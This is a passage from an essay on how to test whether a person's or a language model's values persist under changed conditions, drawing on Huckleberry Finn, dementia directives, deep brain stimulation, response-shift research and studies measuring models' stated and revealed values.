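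Reporting all three takes more work and produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of reporting a change that didn't happen, and the errors are again independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. The tester should therefore still say in advance which result answers the main question. Daniel's sister might write in February that she wants to know whether the children can count on his weekends, that she will judge this by the Saturdays he is free to refuse, and that she will accept his working one in four. She can also record what he says and what he concludes after a week away. If he is working three Saturdays in four by October, he has failed her test, and she can't change that by deciding afterward that she was really asking about his feelings.

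## How the verdict changes when words, choices and reflection disagree

A tester who reports all three baselines will sometimes get three different answers. Suppose Daniel often has to choose between honesty and loyalty at work. When a colleague has misled a customer, he can tell the customer or cover for the colleague. His sister measures how much weight he gives each value, once in February at his old job and again in October. For his stated values, she asks him to divide 100 points between the two. For his revealed values, she takes the share of real conflicts he settled in favour of honesty. For his endorsed values, she asks him to divide the points again after a week away from work.

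| Baseline | Honesty and loyalty in February | Honesty and loyalty in October | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0 |
| Revealed | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Endorsed | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. In Daniel's choices, honesty lost 0.3 and loyalty gained 0.3, so the distance is 0.3. With a tolerance of 0.1 on every baseline, his stated values persisted, but his revealed and endorsed values did not.

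That tolerance works for his choices only if his sister saw many of them. If nothing had changed and Daniel had a 35% chance of choosing honesty in every conflict, the difference between the two shares would have a standard deviation of about 0.21 with ten conflicts on each side, so a gap of 0.3 would not be unusual. With a hundred on each side, the standard deviation would be about 0.07, and a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

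His sister could get a larger figure by comparing what he said in February with what he did in October. That difference is 0.4, but 0.1 of it already existed in February, when he gave honesty 0.6 in words and 0.5 in practice. The same comparison can also hide a change. If honesty had fallen from 0.9 to 0.6 in his choices, the comparison would show no change, because his words in February also gave it 0.6.

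In October, Daniel's considered view is halfway between his words and his choices, 0.2 from each. He may have come to care less about honesty without noticing, or he may be talking himself into accepting what the job makes him do.

### Eight patterns

Six explanations cover most cases like this. Under *pressure*, someone acts differently because the consequences of their choices have changed. In a *lapse*, they act against values they still hold. In *unnoticed drift*, their values change but their self-image doesn't. In *rationalization*, they adjust their considered view to excuse what they are already doing. With *changed rhetoric*, only their words change. A *conversion* is a real change of values that the person accepts.

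| Stated | Revealed | Endorsed | Likeliest reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | The values persisted | The new conditions never put them to the test |
| Same | Same | Changed | The start of a conversion | The new surroundings swayed the reflection |
| Same | Changed | Same | Pressure or a lapse | Unnoticed drift, with reflection repeating old principles |
| Same | Changed | Changed | Unnoticed drift | Rationalization of conduct that began under pressure |
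| Changed | Same | Same | Changed rhetoric | A more accurate description of values the person always had |
| Changed | Same | Changed | A conversion that habit is holding back | Changed rhetoric that has spread to the reflective answers |
| Changed | Changed | Same | Pressure to fit in | A conversion that reflection hasn't caught up with |
| Changed | Changed | Changed | A conversion | Rationalization that has reached the person's words too |

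Nobody has counted how often each reading turns out to be right, so "likeliest" rests on ordinary experience of people and not on data.

Daniel's words stayed the same while his choices and considered view changed, which suggests drift, though rationalization could also explain it. His sister could try to tell which it was by waiting until he leaves the sales job. If he goes back to telling customers the truth, and his considered view also returns to 0.6, he was probably making excuses for something he did under pressure. If he covers for colleagues at the next job too, where nobody expects it, drift looks more likely. The order of events is weaker evidence. Rationalization requires the conduct to change first, but people also learn from what they do, so a considered view that changes after conduct may be sincere.

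When only the choices change, pressure is usually the first thing to suspect, as with the seminarians who hurried past a sick man. But only the choices change, too, when an unwilling addict gets treatment and stops. His lapse came before the change, and the treatment ended it. A tester can tell whether a lapse is starting or ending by comparing choices with endorsed values before and after the change. Daniel's gap grew from 0.1 to 0.2, so he moved further from what he endorses, while the addict's gap closed.

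### Huckleberry Finn

The three kinds of values can also persist while contradicting each other. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) examines the chapter of Mark Twain's novel in which Huck almost turns in his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery with Huck's help. They are travelling down the Mississippi on a raft. As they get close to the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him because Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. When Jim says he will steal his children out of slavery if he can't buy them, Huck is horrified and decides to paddle ashore and report him.

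The decision makes Huck feel wonderful. As he sets off, Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Two men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth, can't do it, and says the man is white.

Bennett describes this as a victory of sympathy, by which he means any kind of fellow feeling, over a bad morality. All of Huck's reasons favor betraying Jim. Jim's words make Huck feel sick, without giving him a new argument or reminding him of the claims of friendship. Huck concludes that he was too weak to do right.

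Suppose the distribution shift is the arrival of the two men, after which helping Jim requires lying to someone's face rather than just floating along beside him. Huck still says that it is wrong to help a slave escape, so his stated values persisted. He had been helping Jim all the way down the river and helps him again when it is harder, so his revealed values persisted too, apart from the few minutes he spent paddling towards the shore. When he thinks it over back on the raft, he still judges that he did wrong, so his endorsed values also persisted.

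Huck therefore passes the persistence test on every baseline, although his choices favour Jim and his words and reflection favour Miss Watson. A tester who compared his earlier principles with his later conduct would wrongly report that his values had collapsed, because he had never lived by those principles on the raft.

What Huck professes does change in one way. He reasons that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so there is no point in learning to do right, and he resolves to do whatever comes handiest. If "doing the right thing" is one of the values in his profile, he now gives it much less weight, though he hasn't changed his mind about what the right thing is.

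If Huck's words or his reflection are the baseline, the values that survived were those of a slave-owning society, and the best thing he did was fail to live by them. Bennett accepts this as a description of Huck, and thinks Huck's mistake was to treat his principles as fixed. Huck could have revised them in light of his sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. But Bennett doesn't want sympathy to win every time. He thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, and that soldiers who saw terrible things in it should not have let their feelings turn them into pacifists.

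This matters for the design of an idealization procedure. If the procedure consists only of arguments, Huck will probably decide against Jim every time, because he has no arguments in Jim's favor. If it also makes Huck picture Jim's recapture, he might revise the principle.

*Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply in the same journal, points out that on Bennett's account a victory for sympathy is also a victory for irrationality over reason. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly has since defended Huck against this charge. In her view, his time with Jim has taught him to see Jim as a person like himself, though he never puts this into words, and that perception stops him. He is responding to the fact that makes it right to help Jim. If Arpaly is right, his lie to the two men is good evidence of what he cares about, and he is mistaken to see it as weakness.

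Bennett's second case is awkward for the view that Huck's real values were in the feeling he couldn't suppress. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, told his generals that it was glorious to carry out mass murder and remain "decent fellows". He also suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to inner conflict. If Huck's feeling counts as evidence of his values, it is hard to see why Himmler's nausea shouldn't count too. A defender of revealed values can reply that Huck acted on his sympathy and Himmler didn't, which is a point in favour of judging people by their choices.

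### The directive and the happy patient

Huck could at least say what he thought before and after the shift. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who could no longer follow the books she was reading but seemed remarkably happy. Suppose that years earlier, while she was well, she signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

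Margo's directive is good evidence of her earlier stated values. If a nurse asks whether she would like medicine to make her better, she may well say yes, which looks like a change in her values. But she may not know that she has dementia, so she isn't answering the question she settled in the directive, which was whether to prolong her life if she had dementia.

Her choices raise a similar difficulty. She paints, eats with pleasure and takes her pills, which suggests that she enjoys her life. But she isn't weighing a longer life against the dignity that the directive was meant to protect, because she can no longer make that comparison. She last made it when she signed the directive.

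On the endorsed baseline, the result depends on the idealization procedure. If it restores her memory and reasoning, it will probably produce someone very like the woman who signed, so the test will find almost by construction that her values persisted. If it uses only what she can accept with her present abilities, she may have no considered view. The table of eight patterns has no row for this case, which a tester should record as missing rather than as a change in her values.

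Dworkin thought that doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished *experiential interests*, in having enjoyable experiences, from *critical interests*, in living the kind of life one judges to be good. As *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives* explains, he held that people are worse off when their critical interests go unsatisfied, and he generally ranked these interests above experiential ones. On his view, Margo still had her critical interests after she could no longer think about them. He accepted the awkward result that doctors would let a cheerful woman die of a curable illness.

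The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser rejected this. She argued that the interests of patients who can't decide for themselves depend on their current physical and mental capacities. If Margo can no longer care about dignity in the sense she once did, overriding her present contentment for the sake of dignity does not benefit her. But this view also has the awkward implication that a lifelong vegetarian who has forgotten her reasons, and who enjoys whatever she is served, no longer has any interest in avoiding meat.

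Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, challenges a premise in each of Dworkin's two arguments, one based on the patient's well-being and the other on her autonomy. She rejects the well-being argument's premise that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. If she is right, these patients may have more endorsed values to test than Margo's case suggests. For example, a retired lawyer in the earlier stages of the disease might once have put her career first and now care most about comforting the other residents of her nursing home. A tester could ask whether she would think it a loss to stop caring about them. If she would, she probably has a new value that she endorses, and the change in her looks more like a conversion than a decline. A tester therefore needs to find out what each patient can still do, because the diagnosis alone doesn't show this.

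### With the stimulator on and off

Doctors can't lift dementia for an afternoon to ask a patient what she thinks, but they can do something close to this when a patient is being treated with deep brain stimulation. In this treatment, used mainly for Parkinson's disease, implanted electrodes pass a current through structures deep in the brain. The current can affect mood, thinking and attitudes to risk. Most of these effects fade once the device is off, though this can take a few hours.

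Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, imagine Ruth, a patient with bowel cancer who also has a brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease. Surgeons offer her a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer, or a harder one that might remove it. With the stimulator on, she moves better but her mood is low, and she refuses the harder operation. With it off, she feels more confident and leans towards it. Both times she understands the options well enough to be legally capable of deciding for herself.

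Consent to an operation is both a statement and a choice, so Ruth's stated and revealed values seem to change together. If she thinks about it for a day in each state and stands by each answer, her endorsed values seem to change too. In most people, a change on all three baselines would suggest a conversion, but a nurse can reverse Ruth's change with a switch, so it hardly counts as one.

Her values may not have changed. She might want a long life and dread a hard recovery just as much in both states, while the low mood makes her expect the recovery to go badly. A tester could ask her in each state how likely she thinks the operation is to succeed. If the two estimates differ enough to explain the two decisions, her revealed values may have persisted.

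If the conflict survives this check, doctors still have to act on one of the answers. Meier and D'Sa set out five ways to proceed:

| Approach | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the preference from the patient's usual state | She will probably live with the result in that state | Her stimulation may have to change later |
| Follow the latest decision | She has had the most time and information | She may have spent very little time in that state |
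| Follow the earliest decision | It often comes from her usual state | She had the least time to think, and the law lets her change her mind |
| Confront her with her reasoning from the other state | It gives the fullest picture of her views | It takes a lot of time and may not produce agreement |
| Redesign the treatments until she picks the same one in both states | It removes the conflict | It may be impossible, or leave her with little real choice |

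Confronting the patient with her own reasoning comes closest of these to testing endorsed values. Doctors record her reasons word for word, switch the device to its other state, wait for the effects to settle, and ask her to decide and explain her decision again. They show her the first set of reasons only after she has done this. They would also have to switch the device back and have her respond to the second set to test both states equally.

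If she still gives two answers, she has no neutral state from which to judge between them, because the device is always either on or off. She also remembers the first round, so switching the device back doesn't quite restore the person who gave the first answer. Here, Carlsmith's problem of how to choose an idealization procedure affects whether a surgeon removes a tumour.

Kraemer (2011), in *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant*, describes some patients who feel that they are no longer themselves under deep brain stimulation. Others feel like themselves only with it, and look back on their life with untreated Parkinson's disease as a time of alienation. The evidence is thin, since Kraemer relies on three published case studies, and Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues, in *I Miss Being Me*, on interviews with 17 patients. But even a few clear cases are enough to rule out a general policy of treating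 the patient without stimulation as the real one.

Meier and D'Sa are cautious about involving relatives as judges, even those who have known a patient for decades, partly because a patient who can still decide for herself would have to agree to it. *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value* (2017) advises families to leave patients room to work out what shared values mean to them, since patients can feel alienated when others seem to impose values on them.

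Feeling like oneself is also different from being able to decide. *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013) warns that stimulation can force a choice between the two. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes such a choice, made by a 62-year-old man who became manic three years after getting his implant. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed. They found no setting that avoided both problems. With the stimulation off, he was competent to decide, and he chose to have it on and live on a psychiatric ward.

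If switching the device on is the change of conditions, his revealed values did not persist, at least on a simple reading of his spending. Yet he chose to have the device on when his mind was clearest. That choice doesn't show that he endorsed the values he showed when manic, because he may have hated the thought of those debts but hated being bedridden even more. A tester who asks only "Do you accept being in this state?" can't tell whether he embraced those values or put up with them in order to walk.

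Other patients reject their own behavior. In one reported case, a 70-year-old man became hypersexual after getting a stimulator and kept demanding sex from his partner. Once satisfied, he returned to his normal self and had to face that he couldn't control urges he didn't want. His choices changed but his view of them didn't. That fits the table's description of a lapse, although the word sounds too much like blame for something an electrode caused.

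### Which self do observers call the true one?

Most readers of Twain want to say the boy who lied for Jim was the real Huck. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested whether observers' own morals guide such judgements. In their first experiment, 130 people imagined someone very different from themselves who had changed. Some changes were morally good, such as a neglectful father becoming devoted, some were the same changes in reverse, and some were neutral, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. For each change, participants decided whether it came from the person's "true self" (the deepest part of their being), their "surface self" (what they had learned from society or other people) or neither. They also rated how far the person was now being true to themselves. Good changes seemed to participants to reflect the true self more than bad ones did.

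Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the experiment with 803 Americans. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the four good changes they read about to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the four bad changes and 1.46 of the four neutral ones. The effect was roughly half the size of the original and varied between stories. When participants had to choose between the two selves in the story about a boss, more of them attributed the change for the worse to the true self (233) than the change for the better (180). On the rating scale, however, responses favoured the good change in all eight stories.

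This result alone might reflect a sensible guess that most people are decent underneath. In the second experiment, which originally had 201 participants, Newman and colleagues used changes whose merits are a matter of political dispute. Four moved towards conservative values, such as an atheist becoming religious, and four towards liberal ones, such as someone who denied global warming coming to support environmental protection. Participants rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" whether the person's true self had emerged. These are the average ratings in Lee and Feldman's repeat, on a nine-point scale:

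| Direction of the change | 414 liberals | 218 conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Towards liberal values | 6.11 | 5.57 |
| Towards conservative values | 4.89 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives each saw more of the true self in changes they approved of. This pattern was weak in the original experiment and strong in the repeat. Both groups were judging the same imaginary people, so a general belief in human decency can't make both right.

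These participants judged changes, whereas a tester choosing a baseline has to decide between conflicting kinds of evidence about one person. Knobe has written about a closer case, that of the evangelical preacher Mark Pierpont, who, as the blog Practical Ethics recounts, urged gay people to seek a "cure" while fighting his own attraction to men. His considered beliefs conflicted with his desires. In the essay that MindBlog (2011) quotes, Knobe writes that many philosophers would look for the real Pierpont in his moments of reflection, while people outside philosophy tend to look in his suppressed urges. But when Knobe and a colleague put questions like this to liberals and conservatives, the answers depended on the participants' own values. In research on this kind of conflict, liberals were more likely to assign the homosexual desire to the true self, and conservatives the belief that it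 was wrong.

People therefore seem to trust reflection or desire depending on which gives the answer they like. This may not apply to trained testers, because the participants were members of the public judging strangers from a few lines of text, with no method to follow. But a tester who has read Huck's story also knows which baseline makes Huck look good, and could choose it for that reason.

One check is to compare the case with another that has the same structure but reversed morals. Bennett describes a mother whose sick, frightened baby clings to her and screams when she tries to hand it to the doctor. Suppose she can't bear it and keeps hold of the child. Like Huck, she follows a feeling against a principle she sincerely accepts. Most people would probably say that she really wanted her baby treated and that holding on was a moment of weakness. A tester who says that Huck's conduct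 showed what he really valued needs to point to some difference between the two cases besides approving of what he did.

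## Whether the change lies in the values or in the measurement

Daniel split his 100 points between honesty and loyalty the same way in February and October, so his stated values seemed to have persisted. That conclusion depends on the assumption that he meant the same thing by "honesty" both times. If he had given honesty fewer points in October, we would need the same assumption to conclude that his values had changed.

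### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein (1984), in *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change*, quote three definitions from Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976). *Alpha change* is a real change that someone reports while the scale and their idea of what it measures stay fixed. In *beta change*, the person has recalibrated the scale, so the same number stands for a different amount. In *gamma change*, the person has redefined the concept being measured.

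Suppose Daniel's sister asks, "How much does honesty matter to you, from 0 to 10?" and he answers 8 in February and 6 in October. He may care less about honesty, which would be alpha change. Or he may care as much as before but rate himself lower because he has met a colleague who gave up a large commission to avoid misleading a customer. That would be beta change. Or he may have thought in February that honesty meant not telling lies, and now think that it also means volunteering a product's faults, which he cares about less. That would be gamma change, and his two ratings would measure different things.

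A change in values and a change in the measurement can also hide each other. If Daniel cares less about honesty but now works among people who lie to customers all day, he may compare himself with them and give himself an 8 again.

### How health research took up the idea

In *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) trace a parallel line of work that began in education. In 1979, Howard and colleagues reported on a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the programme had helped them. Howard and colleagues suspected that the participants were now judging themselves by a different standard, and called this a *response shift*.

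Doctors faced a similar puzzle when patients with life-threatening diseases sometimes reported a stable or even improving quality of life. The health researchers Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (not the Schwartz of the values questionnaires) proposed three explanations. One is *recalibration*. A man who rates his back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after he has had a kidney stone and learned what a 10 feels like. Another is *reconceptualization*, as when someone who has been depressed starts to count exhaustion as part of mental health. These two correspond to beta and gamma change. The third, which Sprangers and Schwartz added, is *reprioritization*, a change in how much the parts of a concept matter. After a car crash that leaves lasting disability, relationships may become more important to someone's quality of life than physical functioning.

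Vanier and colleagues define response shift more narrowly, as occurring when a change in the thing measured doesn't fully explain the change in scores. On this view, Sprangers and Schwartz described possible causes of response shift, not the shift itself.

Reprioritization can distort measurements of health, but it is the kind of change a test of persistence is meant to detect. Suppose a patient's physical functioning is 3 out of 10 and her social life is 8. If she gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, her quality of life comes to 4.5. If she later reverses the weights, it comes to 6.5, although neither her functioning nor her social life has changed. A doctor assessing whether the treatment worked should discount those two points, but someone testing whether her values persisted should report the change in weights, a distance of 0.4 by the measure used for Daniel's honesty and loyalty. It would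 therefore be a mistake to borrow a statistical correction for response shift from health research without checking whether it removes this change.

Gamma change is harder to classify. If Daniel decides that keeping quiet about a fault isn't dishonest, he may have changed how he uses the word, or he may have stopped minding a kind of deception. To find out, his sister could describe a salesman who says nothing about a faulty brake and ask Daniel in both months how bad that is, without using the word "dishonest". If he condemns the salesman equally strongly both times, only his use of the word has changed.

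### The then-test and its reliance on memory

Howard and colleagues also proposed a remedy, the *then-test*. After the change, people rate their present state, then re-rate their earlier state by their present standards. Suppose Daniel answers 6 in October and, looking back, also gives his February self a 6.

| Rating | Score |
|---|---|
| February, at the time | 8 |
| October, at the time | 6 |
| February, as judged in October | 6 |

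The usual comparison gives 6 − 8, a fall of 2. The then-test gives 6 − 6, or no change, and under this test the 2-point gap between his two ratings of February counts as recalibration.

This works only if Daniel remembers what he was like in February. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (McPhail and Haines, 2010) shows how much faulty memory can distort the result. Its example is an imaginary patient, Bill, who rates his health at 3 out of 10 and six months later at 5. Looking back, he gives his earlier health a 9. He also believes he said 6 at the time, because he has forgotten how anxious he was. By the original ratings he improved by 2 points, but by the then-test he got worse by 4. McPhail and Haines correct the then-test result for the 3-point error in his memory, which leaves him 1 point worse.

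They tried this adjustment on 101 older hospital patients. Before it, the ordinary measure of change and the then-test differed by a clinically meaningful amount for 84 patients, and afterwards for only 8. McPhail and Haines conclude that faulty memory caused much of the disagreement, but the arithmetic makes this less convincing than it looks. With pre and post for the ratings given at the time, and then and recall for the two backward-looking answers, the adjusted change is

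(post − then) + (recall − pre) = (post − pre) + (recall − then)

The right-hand side is the ordinary change plus the gap between the two backward-looking answers. That gap was small. On a 100-point scale, patients rated their earlier health at 45.7 on average when they judged it afresh and 47.5 when they tried to remember their original answer, so the two measures were bound to agree after the adjustment. Patients may have forgotten how they felt, or they may have changed their standards and assumed they had always used the new ones.

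Interviews give more direct evidence against the then-test. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, had 24 cancer patients think aloud as they answered seven questions before and after radiotherapy, and again for the then-test. The then-test assumes that people use the same standards for it as for the post-treatment questions, because they answer both within minutes. But patients' standards of comparison differed in 83 cases between those two sets of answers, compared with 70 between the answers before and after treatment. One woman rated her current quality of life at 3 by comparing it with her life before cancer, then rated her life before treatment at 7 by comparing it with how she currently felt. Patients considered the right period and described their earlier condition much as they had at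 the time in only 60 of 162 then-test answers.

People may fill gaps in memory with a theory about how they ought to have changed. Someone who has finished a training course and expects to have improved may remember having been worse than they were. Someone who expects to have stayed the same may remember having been more like their present self than they were.

### Believing that nothing has changed

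Wells and Iyengar (2005), in *Positive illusions of preference consistency*, followed graduating students through a year of looking for work. In the first of two studies, 548 students listed up to ten features of their ideal job in autumn, and many did so again in February and May. They divided the number of features a student listed both times by the number of different features across the two lists. The average was 26% between autumn and May. Even a score this low allows for considerable overlap, since a student who listed ten features each time and repeated four would score 4/16, or 25%. Students may also have left out things they still cared about. However, students' beliefs about how stable their preferences were had almost no relation to how stable their lists were.

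The second study avoided the problem of forgetting by having 609 students rank the same 13 features each time. In February and May, those still taking part also tried to reproduce their previous ranking.

| Interval | Current ranking and remembered earlier ranking | Current ranking and actual earlier ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn to February | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| February to May | 0.53 | 0.47 |

In February, the students remembered their autumn ranking as much closer to their current one than it really was. By May, this difference had nearly disappeared. Their preferences may have settled as they got closer to a job, or the students may have learned the exercise and answered more consistently because they expected it. Wells and Iyengar can't separate these explanations.

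Some of the earlier instability must have been noise, but nobody repeated the ranking within a few days to measure how much. Some of it was also a reasonable response to the search. Between autumn and May, the average rank of a preferred field of work fell from 3.3 to 5.1, while work-life balance rose from 7.7 to 6.1. I would still not accept "my values haven't changed" as evidence of persistence. The students who believed it most firmly also felt less anxious and gloomy about the search, so the belief may be comforting.

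### Testing whether the questions still work the same way

Measurement-invariance tests don't require anyone to remember anything. They need several questions about the same value and answers from a large group. Suppose some salespeople answer questions about admitting mistakes, mentioning faults and correcting a customer's misunderstanding. The tester assumes that one underlying value, v, explains the answers, and that the answer to each question is roughly

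x = a + b × v

plus random error. Here a is the question's starting level, and b is how strongly its answer depends on the value. If the questions work the same way before and after the change of jobs, a and b stay the same, and only v can move.

*Response shift after coronary revascularization* applies the usual procedure to heart patients. The researchers fit one model in which a and b may differ between the two occasions and another in which they must stay the same. If the second fits significantly worse, something about the questions has changed. They then let one number at a time differ to find out which ones changed. For example, if people with v = 4 used to answer 6 to the question about admitting mistakes and now answer 5, while the other questions work as before, a has probably fallen by 1 for that question.

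Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, set out the usual interpretation, in which a change in a means recalibration, a change in b means reprioritization, and a question that starts or stops depending on v at all means reconceptualization. Schmitt used a similar model but took a change in b as a sign of recalibration. The same statistical result can therefore count as a change in values or in measurement, depending on whose method the tester follows.

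The test can also miss a change. It assumes that most of the questions still work as before, because they serve as the standard for judging the rest. If the salespeople became stricter with themselves on every question and all their answers fell by a point, the model would show a fall in v. The test also describes groups, so if half the people raised their standards and half lowered them, it might find nothing.

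Even a clear positive result doesn't show what caused it. Sébille and colleagues give the example of patients whose ratings of their worst pain fall while their pain in general stays much the same. They may have adapted to pain or taken painkillers that work only on acute pain. Similarly, salespeople who rate "mentioning faults" lower may have changed their idea of honesty, or their manager may have forbidden them to mention faults.

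### When the methods disagree

Schmitt and colleagues compared three methods on 110 students who rated their instructor early in a course. Forty-nine rated the instructor again right after the first exam, and the other 61, the control group, did so just before it. A method that compares actual with ideal ratings detected little change of any kind. The then-test detected some alpha and beta change, with more beta change in the control group on one set of ratings. Schmitt's method, a form of invariance test, detected beta change in both groups and gamma change only in the control group. A researcher who had followed only the students who sat the exam might have attributed to it a shift that also occurred in the control group. The study had no independent evidence that any student's standards had changed, so it couldn't show which method was right.

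The health research shows the same disagreement. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, found that 130 of 150 studies had detected at least one response shift, but only 16% of the 4,868 tests for separate effects across those studies were positive. In a follow-up with the same main title, Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues (2024) estimated the chance of a positive result for each method, allowing for other differences between studies. It was 30% for the then-test, 14% for invariance tests and related models, and 50% for methods based on regression. Whether a study detects response shift therefore depends partly on the method chosen.

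Allowing for response shift often alters a study's results. *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes* (Verdam, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found 89 studies that gave enough information to compare the conclusions with and without this allowance. In 61 of them (69%), the allowance altered the size or statistical significance of at least one change. It altered a decision, such as whether a treatment works, in only 8%, but few studies had looked at decisions.

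### What happens when a model may answer "it depends"

A language model usually has no memory of an earlier test, so in a then-test it would only be guessing. But it is easy to measure a model again under different rules. Mahajan and colleagues compared the stated and revealed rankings of 24 models and varied the rules for both. Each test had an expanded and a forced version, and only the expanded version allowed a neutral answer ("equal" or "depends"). The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings.

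The models used the extra options heavily. When they compared values in the abstract, between 48.2% and 100% of their answers were neutral. In the dilemmas, some small Mistral models were neutral nearly every time, while the Llama models mostly still picked a side. The correlation between the stated and revealed rankings depended on where the extra options were available:

| Stated values | Revealed values | Correlation between the two rankings | Its correlation with capability, across 16 models |
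|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models | −0.20 |
| Expanded | Forced | Higher, reaching about 0.7 for the largest Llama model | 0.58 |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

A researcher who used only the second protocol would conclude that more capable models act more consistently with what they say, but would find no clear relationship if they used either of the other two.

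Mahajan and colleagues explain the rise by saying that neutral answers filter out weak preferences, so the stated ranking rests on stronger ones. That is plausible, but the same filter can leave very little to rank. Each of the 16 values appeared in 150 questions, paired with each of the other 15 in both orders and five wordings. If a model is neutral 95% of the time, only about seven or eight answers remain to place each value. When the models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, the revealed ranking often rested on few answers too, and a correlation near zero may reflect only this shortage of data.

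They also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction to follow in the dilemmas. Surprisingly, this often made the model's choices match the ranking less closely, and did so consistently for the Claude models. Earlier work by Liu and colleagues had improved alignment by about 23% with three values and 4% with six, so the instruction may become too hard to apply with sixteen. Or a strict ranking may be a poor description of how these models choose.

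### Altered and repeated questions

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) changed the content of the questions instead of the response options. They took statements that Mazeika and colleagues had used to argue that models have coherent values, and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For instance, to use an invented example, a hospital might treat its patients slightly better in each version. A model that prefers the fourth version to some unrelated outcome should also prefer the fifth to that outcome.

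Ajayi and colleagues kept 100 of these ladders and compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, asking each question 20 times. They then counted how often a model's preference for the ladder statement never fell as the statement improved:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This standard is harsh, because losing one of 20 comparisons at one rung can make a whole ladder fail. The figures are still a reason for caution about small changes in a model's profile, since these models often moved the wrong way when only the quality of the option had changed. They also show that a tester who turns on reasoning between the two measurements could easily mistake its effect for a change in values.

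Models can also give different answers to the same question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times on each item at a low-randomness setting. The models' answers were consistent in mathematics but varied on more than half the items in an emoji-prediction task. Choosing an emoji involves judgement but hardly a moral value, so this is weak evidence about values.

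Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and treated each model's values as a distribution of answers instead of a single point. They found that each model's answers vary around a stable centre, but some models vary much more than others. On their measure of spread, GPT-4.1 scored 0.08 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.48. A shift that would be remarkable in GPT-4.1 could be ordinary in Claude Opus 4.6, so each model needs its own tolerance. An average can also hide the difference between a model that always gives honesty a weight of 0.6 and one that gives it 1 in six answers out of ten and 0 in the rest.

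### Controls for a persistence test

Repeat measurements of agents whose conditions haven't changed set the tolerance, and can also be used to correct the result. If honesty falls by 1.5 points among people who start sales jobs and by 1 point among similar people who stay where they are, the new job probably accounts for only half a point. Subtracting the second group's change also removes the effect of practice, which may have made Wells and Iyengar's students look more consistent by May.

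Both measurements should use the same protocol. For a model, this includes the wording, the order of the options, the reasoning and randomness settings, and any second model that sorts the answers. The same wording can mean something different to a person the second time, so Daniel's sister should include a few fixed cases like the salesman and the faulty brake.

Using several protocols guards against a result that only one would produce, just as using several idealization procedures does for endorsed values. Tests of a model should include one forced and one expanded protocol. If the two disagree, the tester should report that the verdict depends on the method instead of averaging the results.

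Finally, agents need room to say that they have no preference, and the tester needs to count those answers. Suppose a model compares honesty with loyalty in 100 situations before and after further training:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 60 | 15 |
| Loyalty | 20 | 5 |
| It depends | 20 | 80 |

If the tester drops the neutral answers, the model favors honesty in 75% of the rest both before and after the training, so its values seem to have persisted perfectly. If the tester counts neutral answers as a third category, the distance between the two sets of answers is 0.6. The training may have made the model less sure how to weigh the two values, or only more reluctant to commit to an answer. Asking the same 100 questions without a neutral option would help to distinguish these explanations. If the model then favors honesty about as often as it did in a forced-choice version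 before the training, it has probably kept its priorities and become more guarded about stating them.

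## Whether the earlier or the later self should judge

On reflection, Daniel gave honesty a weight of 0.6 in February and 0.4 in October. His sister has chosen endorsed values as her baseline, but she still can't say whether he has got worse, because that depends on whether his earlier or later self sets the standard. In February he would have called the change corruption, but by October he thought he had been naive about what colleagues owe each other.

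Bricker (1980) notes in *Prudence* that people's values change throughout their lives, so someone's idea of the good at one time may conflict radically with their idea of it at another.

### A person whose reward function can change

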